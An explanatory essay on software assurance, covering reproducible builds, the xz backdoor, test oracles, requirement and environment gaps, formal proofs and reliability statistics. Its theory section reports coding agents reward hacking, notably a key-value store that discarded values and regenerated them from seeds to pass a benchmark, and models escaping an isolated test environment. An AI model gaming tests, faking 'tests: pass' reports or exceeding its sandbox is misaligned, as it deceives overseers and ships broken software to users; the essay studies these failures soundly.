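# Passing automated tests versus justified assurance that a system is fit for deployment

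## What a reproducible build, a passed test and a deployment judgement each claim

Software assurance is the work of gaining justified confidence that a computer system will behave acceptably in real use. Much of the evidence now comes from automatic checks, which compile a program, run it on sample inputs and report a pass or a failure. These checks are inexpensive, and people rely on them more now because of coding agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools to write, run and repair software. An agent's change can pass the checks before anyone has read the code. Someone must still make the deployment decision, which is whether to put that version into use, for which users and under what conditions.

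People often overestimate what the evidence behind a deployment decision shows. A build that is identical on two machines, a test suite that passes and a manager's approval may all appear as green marks on the same screen, although they support different claims.

### A payment service, from source to users

A hypothetical small company takes card payments for online shops and sends refunds to their customers. Its most important written rule is that the refunds against a payment must never add up to more than the payment. A shop starts selling in Japan, so a developer has a coding agent add refunds in yen.

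The agent edits the source code, the program's human-readable text, and saves the change in the company's repository, which stores the code and its full history. This triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and checks every change to the code. When the checks pass, a release manager packs the source into a release archive, and a build server compiles the archive into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Operations staff install the binary and give it access to the real bank, and it then refunds the next customer in Osaka who returns a pair of shoes.

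Any of these handovers can go wrong. Someone may alter the source before it reaches the archive, or alter the program between the archive and the binary. Even if nobody tampers with it, the code may be wrong, or it may meet its specification and still be no use to the shop.

### What a matching rebuild establishes

The Reproducible Builds project, a group of free-software developers, works on the step from source code to binary. Anyone can read the source of a free program, but almost everyone installs a ready-made binary (Reproducible Builds, 2026). A flaw introduced during compilation leaves no trace in the source. If an intruder on the payment company's build server adds a routine that copies card numbers, a reviewer could read the entire repository without finding it.

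Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if, given the same source, build environment and instructions, "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The source can be a particular revision in a repository or a source archive. The environment includes the versions of the libraries that the program needs, the compiler settings and the machine's language setting. Artifacts are the files meant for distribution, which do not normally include build logs. Whoever claims reproducibility also specifies which attributes and files are relevant, so the claim is relative to those choices.

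Write *s* for the source, *e* for the environment, *i* for the instructions and *B* for the act of building. The company publishes a binary *b* and asserts that *b* = *B*(*s*, *e*, *i*). If *B* always returns the same bits for the same inputs, outsiders can check that equation:

1. The company publishes the source and the binary, with a record of the environment and the instructions.
2. A rebuilder, on a machine that the company does not control, fetches *s*, recreates *e*, follows *i* and obtains a binary *b′*.
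3. The rebuilder computes a cryptographic hash of each binary, a short fingerprint that two different files will in practice never share, and compares the two.
4. If the hashes differ, the rebuilder opens both files with a comparison tool such as diffoscope and looks for the cause.

If an intruder controls only the company's build server, this check will detect the tampering, because *b* contains the card-copying routine and *b′* does not. To get past it, the intruder would have to corrupt every rebuilder in the same way. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, reserves the phrase "verified reproducible build" for a result that someone has independently reproduced. Once several parties agree on the correct result, any copy that differs from it is suspect.

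A mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. Levsen (2026), a long-standing contributor to the project, names timestamps and build paths (directory names that end up inside the binary) as the common causes in the conference talk *reproduce.debian.net*, and adds that backdoors might be among the rest. A match doesn't rule out an attack either, because every rebuilder uses the same *e*, and if a compiler on that list is malicious, all the copies will still agree. Some developers therefore try to build all the compilers from a tiny starting program that a person can inspect. Malka (2025) mentions one of 357 bytes in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*.

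The payment company can also use a matching hash to confirm that its test results apply to the file in production. CI tested one copy of the program and customers depend on another, so if nobody has compared the two, the company is assuming that the results apply.

### How far one distribution has got

In May, *bits from the release team* (2026) declared that Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that the project cannot reproduce from entering "testing", the staging area for the next release. It also blocks existing packages that used to reproduce and no longer do. Since 2017, the policy had been only that packages "should" build reproducibly.

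The rule has exceptions. According to Levsen, older packages that never reproduced may stay for now, and the release team can lift a block on request. Debian's log of manual overrides has one such entry, first dated 30 September 2026, for the bpftune package on one type of processor.

Behind the rule stands a service that takes each binary package Debian distributes, reads the file in which the original build server recorded its environment, recreates that environment and builds the package again. On 9 May Levsen gave these results for forky, the release in preparation, and trixie, the current stable one:

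| Release | Packages for 64-bit PCs that match | Packages for any processor that match |
|---|---|---|
| forky | 97.2% (512 source packages fail) | 98.3% (419 fail) |
| trixie | 95.6% (803 fail) | 91.7% (2,001 fail) |

He also said that reaching 100% was a political decision, not a technical one. This fits the history, since the tools had existed for years before anyone let them block a package.

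Few other places come close. The payment company would probably ship its service as a container image, which bundles the program with the operating-system files it needs. Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University, in a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in February, examined 2,000 GitHub repositories with build instructions for such images. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were identical when rebuilt. After Solarin adjusted the build set-up, 78.7% of the images still differed when rebuilt. Jens Dietrich and colleagues, whose paper Reproducible Builds covered in July, examined 12,180 releases of popular Python packages. Two rebuilding tools matched the published files byte for byte in 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. A third tool, which ignores harmless differences, could establish equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent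 source.

A build that was once reproducible can also stop being so. In another paper from the July round-up, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid catalogue had once confirmed as reproducible. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those that built still matched, so an outsider could repeat the check for roughly 78% of the versions. The main obstacle was dependencies that had disappeared.

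### The xz backdoor

All of this concerns the step from *s* to *b*. In 2024 an attacker went in one step earlier.

On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, reported on a public security mailing list that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a compression tool widely used on Linux systems, contained a backdoor (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He found it while investigating why logins through ssh, the standard program for remote access, were using so much processor time on his test machines. He had measured the logins at about 0.8 seconds, when 0.3 was normal.

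The attacker had hidden most of the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed sample files for xz's own tests, though Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The trigger, a short addition to a build script, was only in the release archives. When a distribution compiled xz from an archive, the addition unpacked a concealed script from the sample files. That script checked that it was running on 64-bit Linux, with the usual compiler and linker, inside a Debian or RPM package build. If so, it added machine code to liblzma, xz's compression library. Ssh does not use liblzma directly, but several distributions modify ssh so that it loads the library indirectly. On those systems, the added code took over the function that checks a login key.

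Freund said that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer and that much remained unanalysed, but he thought some form of unauthorised access was likely. A year later, Malka stated more firmly that whoever held one particular key could run commands on the machine. Luckily, when Freund wrote, the two versions had reached mostly pre-release distributions.

Xz builds reproducibly, as Malka confirms, so an independent rebuilder who took the release archive as *s*, installed the recorded compiler and followed the packaging instructions would have reproduced the backdoor bit for bit. Those steps meet every condition the hidden script checks for, so the script would have run, and the infected library's hash would have matched the published one. The equation held even though *s* was compromised. A check of the archive's signature would also have passed, because the signer was the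 attacker, a maintainer under the name Jia Tan who had worked their way into the project over about three years.

Malka still sees a use for reproducibility here. He proposes building xz twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the snapshot that GitHub generates from the repository, and comparing the binaries. With xz 5.6.1 they would have differed. Comparing the two sources directly works badly because archives legitimately contain generated files, such as manuals and configuration scripts, that the repository lacks. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, considers two other remedies. Distributions could stop building from archives that differ from the repository, or someone could write a recipe that derives the archive from the repository and let outsiders verify it.

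Debian now audits this step too. According to Debian, its Debaudit service, which Lucas Nussbaum announced in March 2026, compares source packages with their upstream originals or repositories. Reproducible Builds (2026) calls this "the preceding step" to rebuilding binaries. These measures would have exposed the xz trigger because it was absent from the repository. If the attacker had also committed it there, the comparisons would have shown no discrepancy, and only someone who read the code or noticed slow logins could have caught it. Levsen makes the general point in his slides that insecure software remains insecure when people build it reproducibly.

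### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares what happens with what should happen. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the output counts as correct, such as a stored number, a formula, an older version of the program or a person looking at a screen. A pass therefore means that this version gave outputs that this oracle accepts, on these inputs and in this environment.

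The payment company's coding agent has written code for yen refunds and a test for it. The program counts money in hundredths, since all its other currencies have cents. The test refunds 5,000 yen and checks that the program sends the bank the number 500000. It does, so the test passes. But the bank handles yen in whole units, so it will read this as half a million yen. The rule about totals doesn't catch the error, because the program also converts the original payment into hundredths before comparing the two.

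The test's oracle contains the same false assumption as the program, so the test will pass on the developer's laptop, in CI and every night for a year. An independent rebuild will yield the same binary, with the same error. Repeatability is still valuable, because if a verdict changes from run to run, nobody can tell a fault from an accident. But repeatability only removes chance variation, and chance did not cause this error, so running the test more times will not reveal it.

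CI automates checks of this kind without changing what they establish. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) includes a table of what a CI run can and cannot establish. A run can establish that the syntax is valid, the program builds, the existing tests pass and the code follows the style rules. It cannot establish that the code does the right thing, the tests are sufficient, the design is sound or the change matches what was intended. The paper also describes a weaker signal used by some systems that coordinate agents. These systems search an agent's report for a phrase such as "tests: pass" and take it as proof that the tests ran, although the agent could have written the phrase without running them.

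Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, put the working loop of a developer or coding agent in one line. Given requirements *R*, a set of assumptions *M* about the environment and an evaluator *E*, the agent revises the program *P* until

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

The evaluator can be a test suite, a code review or even a mathematical proof. Nothing in the loop compares *R* with what people want or *M* with the world, so a system can pass any number of times and still have a requirement gap or an environment gap.

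Engineers have long drawn much the same distinction between verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need where they will use it. The yen test verified the software against a misunderstanding. A small validation test, with one refund of 5,000 yen made through the bank's own trial system and somebody reading the resulting statement, would have found the error in a minute.

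### What a judgement of fitness claims

Suppose the company's head of operations now has to decide. A useful decision might allow version 4.2, in this configuration, to send refunds of up to 50,000 yen for this one shop until the end of the month, while an accountant compares the program's records with the bank's each evening. This is a conditional claim about the future and about consequences. It also includes a choice that no check can supply, which is how large a loss the company is prepared to risk to serve the shop now.

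Krentsel and colleagues define assurance in their loop as justified confidence that the program will do what the responsible people want when it runs in the real world. Those people may not know in advance what they want. Their example is someone who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. No earlier test could have covered that requirement because nobody had thought of it.

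An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a stated claim about a system. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. The payment company's assurance case would list the matching rebuild and the test results as evidence, each under the narrow claim it supports, and its author would have to explain in writing why they are enough for real refunds. The explanation could still be wrong, but a colleague who knows how banks handle yen could object to a specific sentence in it.

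For the payment service, the signals compare as follows.

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An independent rebuild matches | The binary came from the stated source, environment and instructions | Whether the source or a shared compiler is malicious; whether the program works |
| The release archive agrees with the repository | Nobody added material while packing the release | Whether the repository itself is sound |
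| A test passes | This version satisfied this oracle on these inputs | Other inputs; errors in the oracle; the behaviour of the real bank |
| A CI run passes | The change built and met every check in the pipeline | Whether the checks suffice and the change is what people wanted |
| An assurance case exists | Someone has set out why the evidence should justify a stated claim | Whether the argument holds and its assumptions are true |
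| Someone judges the version fit to deploy | A person accepts its use under stated conditions | Whether that person had the authority and understood the evidence |

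## Theory: why meeting the written requirements can leave a system unfit for use

The yen refund went wrong because of a false belief about the bank. In 1997 two requirements researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, published a general account of where such errors occur, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". According to Zave, their framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete the work on requirements.

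### From the program to its effect in the world

Zave and Jackson separate the machine, the computer running the new program, from its environment, the part of the world where people will observe and judge the effects. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) places the requirement *R* in the environment. The payment company's requirement is that the customer in Osaka gets 5,000 yen back. The program can only exchange messages with the bank, and the specification *S* covers only that exchange. Whether the money then reaches her account depends on the domain assumptions *W*, which are supposed facts about the bank and the card network that are independent of the program.

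Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write the scheme for a program *P* as two conditions:

*P* ⊨ *S*  and  *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*.

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees". The program *P* guarantees the specification, and the specification and the assumptions *W* together guarantee the requirement *R*, so *P* meets *R* wherever *W* holds. Jackson treats the step to *R* as a deduction that needs no further knowledge of the environment. If an engineer needs another fact about the bank to complete the deduction, that fact belongs in *W*, where somebody can check it.

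Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification *S* is to switch the motor off when the sensor at the requested floor comes on. An engineer can deduce that the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car travels 11 inches instead of 8, it will stop 2.75 inches too high and passengers will trip, although the program still satisfies *S* and passes every test of it.

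Each link in the scheme needs a different kind of check:

- An ordinary test, with a simulated bank or a simulated sensor, examines *P* ⊨ *S* for the inputs that someone chose.
- The deduction from *S* and *W* to *R* is reasoning, and people have to check it as reasoning.
- Whether *W* is true depends on the environment, so someone has to measure the brake or ask the bank. Jackson recommends careful study and discussion with experts in the field.
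- Whether *R* is the right requirement is a question for the people who want the system.

In the yen case, the program met its specification and the deduction was valid, since a bank that reads amounts in hundredths would have paid out 5,000 yen. Only *W* was false. A trial refund tests the whole chain, but only for that one refund.

An ordinary word can hide such an assumption. Jackson recalls the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was wired to the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it showed only whether the current was on. Someone had treated "the current is off" and "the valve is shut" as the same fact, and the indicator would have passed a test that checked it against the current.

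### Intent, requirements and the real world

Zave and Jackson's formula takes *R* as given and has no symbol for the world as it really is. Krentsel and colleagues add both missing pieces. They write *I* for intent, meaning what the responsible people want from the deployed system. Intent has no authoritative written form, because as soon as someone writes part of it down, that text belongs to the requirements. They also distinguish the real world from the environment model, which is the set of conditions that the checkers assume. Unfortunately, they reuse some of the older letters for other things:

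| What the symbol stands for | Zave and Jackson | Krentsel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the responsible people want | no separate symbol | *I* |
| The written requirement about effects in the world | *R* | *R* |
| The written specification of the program at its boundary | *S* | also part of *R* |
| Assumptions about the environment | *W* (in Jackson's paper, *E*) | *M* |
| The environment as it really is | no symbol | *W* |
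| The program | *P* | *P* |
| The procedure that accepts or rejects the program | no symbol | *E* |

The meaning of "specification" also varies. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) uses it for the whole reference that people check code and tests against, and notes that Jackson's sense is narrower. From here on, the letters have the meanings that Krentsel and colleagues give them.

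Their three gaps are easiest to see with sets. Let *M* be the set of conditions that the checkers assume and *W* the set that will occur in use. Let *R* be the set of behaviours that the written requirements permit and *I* the set that the responsible people would accept, and write *P*(*x*) for what the program does under condition *x*. Before deployment, people want to know that *P*(*x*) is in *I* for every *x* in *W*. A passed test suite shows only that *P*(*x*) is in *R* for a finite sample of conditions from *M*. To get from the sample to the conclusion, three things have to hold:

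1. *P*(*x*) is in *R* for every *x* in *M*, and not just for the sample. If this fails and the evaluator accepts the program anyway, there is an evaluation gap.
2. *W* ⊆ *M*, so every condition that occurs in use is one that the checkers assumed. If this fails, there is an environment gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the model gap.
3. *R* ⊆ *I*, so everything that the requirements permit is acceptable. If this fails, there is a requirement gap.

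Sion and April call the difference between the specification and the program the "conformance gap". They use "evaluation gap" only for the amount by which the pass rate on visible tests exceeds the pass rate on hidden tests.

A requirement gap can come from an omission, as when "put and get values" leaves out that the values should survive a crash. It can also come from ambiguity, as when the networking and billing teams understand "prioritise VIP traffic" differently. Requirements can conflict, or go out of date when the law or the product changes. An environment gap can come from a test whose stand-in for an outside service doesn't enforce the real service's request limit, or from a proof that assumes a disk saves data at moments when it doesn't.

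All three gaps can lead to a false acceptance, in which the evaluator passes a program that would violate intent under at least one real condition. That condition may never occur, so a false acceptance can stay harmless for years. A program can also fail in use without a false acceptance. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that ran correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update left it too little memory.

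Reward hacking is a special case of false acceptance in which the development loop selects a program because behaviour that violates intent improves the measured objective. A requirement gap or an environment gap lets that behaviour through. For example, an agent is reward hacking if it removes the locks that prevent timing errors because the program then runs faster and no assumed workload would expose the damage, whereas a timing error that simply slips past the tests is an ordinary defect. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Reward hacking also differs from hallucination, where the agent works from a requirement or assumption it made up, such as a rule that the payment service should silently drop duplicate refund requests.

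### A key-value store that did not keep its values

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build such stores from scratch, each for a particular machine and traffic pattern. One agent proposed a design, another wrote the code, and a test harness then checked correctness and measured throughput, the number of operations per second. This cycle ran for up to 50 rounds in the reported experiments.

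In an early version of this set-up, one store had made no progress for about 12 rounds on a standard benchmark when its throughput rose about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the routine that answers reads. The trick worked like this:

1. The benchmark calculates each value from its key *k* and a small seed *s*, so that *v* = *g*(*k*, *s*), and writes *v* to the store.
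2. The store throws *v* away and keeps a 16-byte seed for the key.
3. When the benchmark asks for the value, the store calculates *g*(*k*, *s*) again and returns the result.
4. The correctness test compares the returned bytes with *v*, finds them identical and passes the store.

The gain came from fitting the seeds in memory. The paper's sample configuration has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB, so a store that keeps the actual values has to fetch many of them from disk. The seeds would take only 4 GB. But a real client might write a delivery address, which no formula can recover from the key, and a store that kept only seeds would return 100 meaningless bytes instead.

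Krentsel and colleagues admit that they did not think to include a requirement that the store keep whatever a client supplies. They also find that the benchmark relied on values being predictable, whereas real values are arbitrary.

The second diagnosis is convincing, but the first is open to dispute. The sample requirements that Liu and colleagues print already include the rule that a read returns the last value written. A store that returns a calculated string in place of an address breaks that rule, so on this reading the requirements were adequate and only the environment gap remains. The failure could also be an evaluation gap, because the sample workload description fixes the size of the values but not their content. If the assumed conditions include arbitrary values, the program violated *R* within *M* and the tests failed to sample the right case. The classification depends on which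 conditions *M* includes, and nobody can say exactly which those are when the assumptions exist only as benchmark code.

The two papers suggest several repairs, and each does a different job.

| Repair | Gap it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Require the store to preserve any value that a client supplies | Requirement gap | The old benchmark would still accept recalculated values |
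| Run the benchmark on values with hidden randomness | Environment gap | Any storage duty missing from the requirements is still missing |
| Add tests of recovery after a restart and of behaviour when memory is short | Evaluation gap, once the requirements and assumptions cover those events | Events that nobody has listed |
| Compare returned values with written ones in production | None directly, but an alarm tells people what to revise | Some clients may already have received wrong data |

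Krentsel and colleagues would also release the repaired store to a small group of users first, which limits the damage from whatever the other repairs missed.

Whether a shortcut is a hack can depend on where the system will be deployed. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, on a trace of production traffic from Meta, the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. The agent's store used each key directly as a position in a table, which was fast but would return wrong data for most other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues fixed this by scrambling the keys. They say that if the intended deployment does have such keys, the developers should state this in the workload description, which would make the same code a legitimate optimisation.

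### Whether anyone can certify the outer gaps closed

Krentsel and colleagues claim that in an open and changing world nobody can, in general, certify that the requirement gap or the environment gap is closed. A company's requirements may happen to be exactly right, but they claim no available evidence could prove it.

The argument for the requirement gap starts from tacit knowledge, because people can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. Liu and colleagues learned this when they specified an "8 GB memory budget" for one store. They had assumed that any reasonable engineer would leave some room, but the agent's first working version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. They could add a field for headroom to the specification only because they had seen this failure. With that field,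 the same agent left about 15% free.

The responsible people cannot avoid the problem by judging every possible behaviour in advance. There are too many cases, and people change their minds when they see a working system. A complete list of cases would also require a complete list of real conditions, so the environment gap would have to be closed first. A model trained on past judgements could predict the rest, but two such models can agree on every recorded case and disagree on the next one, and the records would not show which is right.

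Krentsel and colleagues set a high bar by asking for the permitted behaviours to match the acceptable ones exactly. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well AI models turn informal specifications into formal ones, distinguishes two ways a specification can fail. An incorrect program can satisfy an unsound specification, while an incomplete specification may reject a correct program, which is annoying but much less dangerous. To avoid harm, a company needs only to ensure that every permitted behaviour is acceptable (*R* ⊆ *I*), and it can make this more likely by permitting very little, such as refunds of up to 50,000 yen for one shop. The claim about certification still holds, because someone must judge whether everything permitted is acceptable under every real condition, but a company that permits little has far fewer behaviours to judge.

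Ruling out an environment gap requires certifying *W* ⊆ *M*, which means showing that the model leaves out nothing that matters. Reasoning inside the model cannot show what it leaves out, and a larger model has the same problem. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, and others do not exist yet. Jackson made much the same point in 1997, writing that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He also observed that a new system changes its environment, so the assumptions have to describe the world as it will be after installation.

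The logic seems right, but it applies equally to bridges and medicines, which people reasonably use. It therefore can't be a reason on its own to refuse a deployment, and it doesn't help in choosing between two systems, since neither has a certificate. Jackson's standard is more useful for these decisions. He accepts that the rules connecting a description to the world will always be imperfect, and asks that they be good enough for the world as it will be during the system's working life.

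The claim also has exceptions, and Krentsel and colleagues describe a small one. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns (*x* + *y*) mod 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. Suppose people want only this property, under fixed rules of Boolean logic. Then *R* can state the intent completely and *M* can contain every possible input, all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs. This closes both outer gaps for that property, and a computer can close the evaluation gap by trying every pair. The result does not extend to the circuit's speed, power consumption or behaviour when hot.

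An adder that meets its written requirement can still be unfit for a particular use. If the payment company added up refunds with this adder, a shop could refund 200 and then 100 against a payment of 250. The adder would report a total of 44, so the check that refunds don't exceed the payment would pass. The adder would still meet its requirement, but the requirement would not cover what the company needed.

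### What a formal proof closes

A formal proof shows mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a program meets a precisely written specification. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers all of *M*, rather than the sample covered by a test suite. Teams have done this for substantial systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The conclusion still depends on the proof method being sound and the proof-checking software being correct.

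This is valuable because some defects are almost impossible to find by testing. One of Liu and colleagues' stores occasionally returned a half-written value, violating their sample requirements. They observed this failure once in 225 million reads, and a smaller test suite would very likely have missed it. They conclude that more testing may not be enough for rare paths like this, and that some form of verification is probably necessary.

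A proof cannot close the other two gaps because *R* and *M* are its premises. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) states that a checked proof establishes correctness "relative to the formal contract and its assumptions". For example, if someone asks for a program that sorts a list of refunds, and the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. In *claimcheck* (2026), every specification that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, because the verifier has no access to the English requirement.

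The claimcheck tool is meant to catch such mistakes by having an AI model translate the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original request. Someone who wanted a sorted list of refunds might notice that the translation never says the refunds must be kept. This check would catch an error made in formalizing the request, but it would miss a request that misstated what the person wanted, because the request and the translation would contain the same mistake.

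*Intent Formalization* (2026) is more optimistic about proof. It argues that as developers stop reading AI-generated code, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that the code matches what the user wants. The argument about scale is persuasive, since a machine can check a proof of code that nobody has time to read. But the machine checks the code against the specification, so whether the code matches what the user wants still depends on whether the specification is right. Writing a specification often helps, because it forces people to state their assumptions, and a failed proof can produce a counterexample that reminds them of something they forgot. In those cases the proof attempt narrows the gap between the specification and what the user wants, but only because a person has looked at the result and changed the specification or its assumptions.

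### Why more reviewers may add little

Another common response is to add reviewers, especially now that AI agents can review code cheaply. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who work from the same requirements, assumptions, tests and context judge the program against the same premises. They may find more defects, but they provide no new evidence that the premises are true.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the document describing the bank is wrong about yen. A reviewer who only compares the code with the document has the same chance of approving matching code, say 90%, whether the document is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the probability of either, so after ten such approvals the chance that the document is wrong is still 5%. The company would learn more about whether the document is right by calling the bank.

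The calculation assumes that reviewers know nothing beyond the documents, which is rarely quite true. A human reviewer exposed the key-value store, knowing from experience that a sixfold gain was suspicious. An AI reviewer can bring general knowledge too. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, an auditing agent compared the code with the specification and identified the store that depended on closely packed keys, even though the specification had not forbidden this. So extra reviewers can help with the outer gaps when they know something the documents leave out, but they are less likely to know details such as how one particular bank handles yen.

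### What theory leaves to measurement

None of these definitions specifies how often a condition must occur, so a single real condition is enough for a false acceptance, whether it occurs every morning or once a century. Krentsel and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate that frequency either.

The few counts available differ enormously. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without their own planning and auditing agents, it produced reward hacks in at least four of 18 configurations. One of these stores again recalculated values instead of keeping them. Those runs pushed hard for speed, and one would expect such shortcuts under that pressure. Krentsel and colleagues also cite a review by Anthropic of 141,006 runs of its models in security evaluations. In three runs, about one in 47,000, a model reached the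 internet through a misconfigured test environment that was supposed to be isolated and gained access to a real organisation's systems. That figure counts only the runs in which the false assumption led to a breach, and the assumption may have been false in many more.

The payment company cannot determine from either rate how often its refunds will fail. It would need a record of its own service in use, which a new service does not have.

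## Statistics: how much reliability a run of passed tests can support

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his lecture *On the reliability of programs* that testing is a good way "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was the multiplication instruction of his university's computer. It multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying each one once, at 2^14 per second, would have taken about 30,000 years. Trying every pair of inputs is practical for an 8-bit adder but for very few other systems.

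Dijkstra also remarked that the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, and that from a simple-minded point of view only that fraction matters. He rejected this view because a programmer who writes *x* × *y* relies on every product being right, but it is often good enough for a deployment decision. The payment company can tolerate a fault that no customer ever triggers. It needs wrong refunds to be rare among those that customers will request, and a sample of requests can provide evidence of how rare they are.

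### What a clean run rules out

Let *p* be the probability that a refund request, picked at random from those the service will really receive, has a wrong result.

1. One such request passes the test with probability 1 − *p*.
2. If the requests are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. The company asks which values of *p* would have made a clean run unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).
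4. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

If the company makes 20,000 refunds a month, the numbers look like this:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Wrong refunds a month at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 200 |
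| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2 |

If one test in the run fails, the company needs about 4,740 tests to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, up from 2,995 with no failures. A report of "0% failures" doesn't support any bound on the failure rate unless it also gives the number of tests.

The 95% describes how often the method leads to a wrong conclusion, but it is easy to misread as the probability that this particular program is good. Suppose every program the company tested had a failure probability of 1 in 500. About one program in 400 would still pass all 2,995 tests, and the company would be wrong about every program that passed.

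### Rates that nobody can test for

For a system that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight control, engineers use a failure rate λ per hour. The chance of *t* hours without failure is e^(−λ*t*), and the rule of three gives *t* = 3/λ. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined possible ways around this problem. They worked at NASA, where such strict requirements were a practical concern. They calculated that if the probability of failure over a ten-hour flight were one in a billion, a single test machine would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 machines in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

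Developers could also repair each fault as it appears, plot the improvement and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The flight requirement, at ten inputs a second, is about 3 in 10^15 per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last alone would take about another 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written versions and voting on their outputs, because nobody can show by testing that the versions fail independently.

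Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, but that testers can exercise ten times a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time ones, and because checking each answer usually takes longer than producing it. Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, is more positive in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

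I see no real conflict here.

Whether testing can provide enough evidence depends on the target failure rate. The payment company's target, below 1 in 10,000, is modest, and the company could support it with 30,000 refunds without a failure, about six weeks of traffic.

### From a clean run to a prediction

People who decide on a deployment usually want to know how likely the system is to keep working. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini answered that question in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayes' rule. The answer needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Suppose an assessor has no idea and treats all rates as equally likely. After *t* failure-free hours, Bayes' rule gives each rate λ a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*), and averaging over those weights gives

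probability of surviving another *s* hours = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

With *s* = *t* this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without failure. For a 95% chance, the period shrinks to the next 19 days. A few months of trials therefore give little support for a claim about decades.

A uniform prior is implausible, however, because it gives far more weight to terrible programs than to good ones. Assessors usually know something about how a program was developed, but seldom enough to specify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few statements they can defend, and uses the most pessimistic prediction from all the priors consistent with those statements.

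In the simplest case, the assessor states only a probability *f* that the program has no faults at all. Let *y* be the chance that a faulty program would have survived the test. It would survive the test and an equally long period afterwards with probability *y*². Given a clean test, the chance of surviving that second period is therefore

(*f* + (1 − *f*)*y*²) / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*y*).

The assessor doesn't know *y*, so the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. With *f* = 0.5 the guaranteed chance is 83%, and with *f* = 0.9 it is 97%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. With *f* = 0 the guaranteed chance falls to zero, because a faulty program could be bad enough to fail soon after passing a test by luck.

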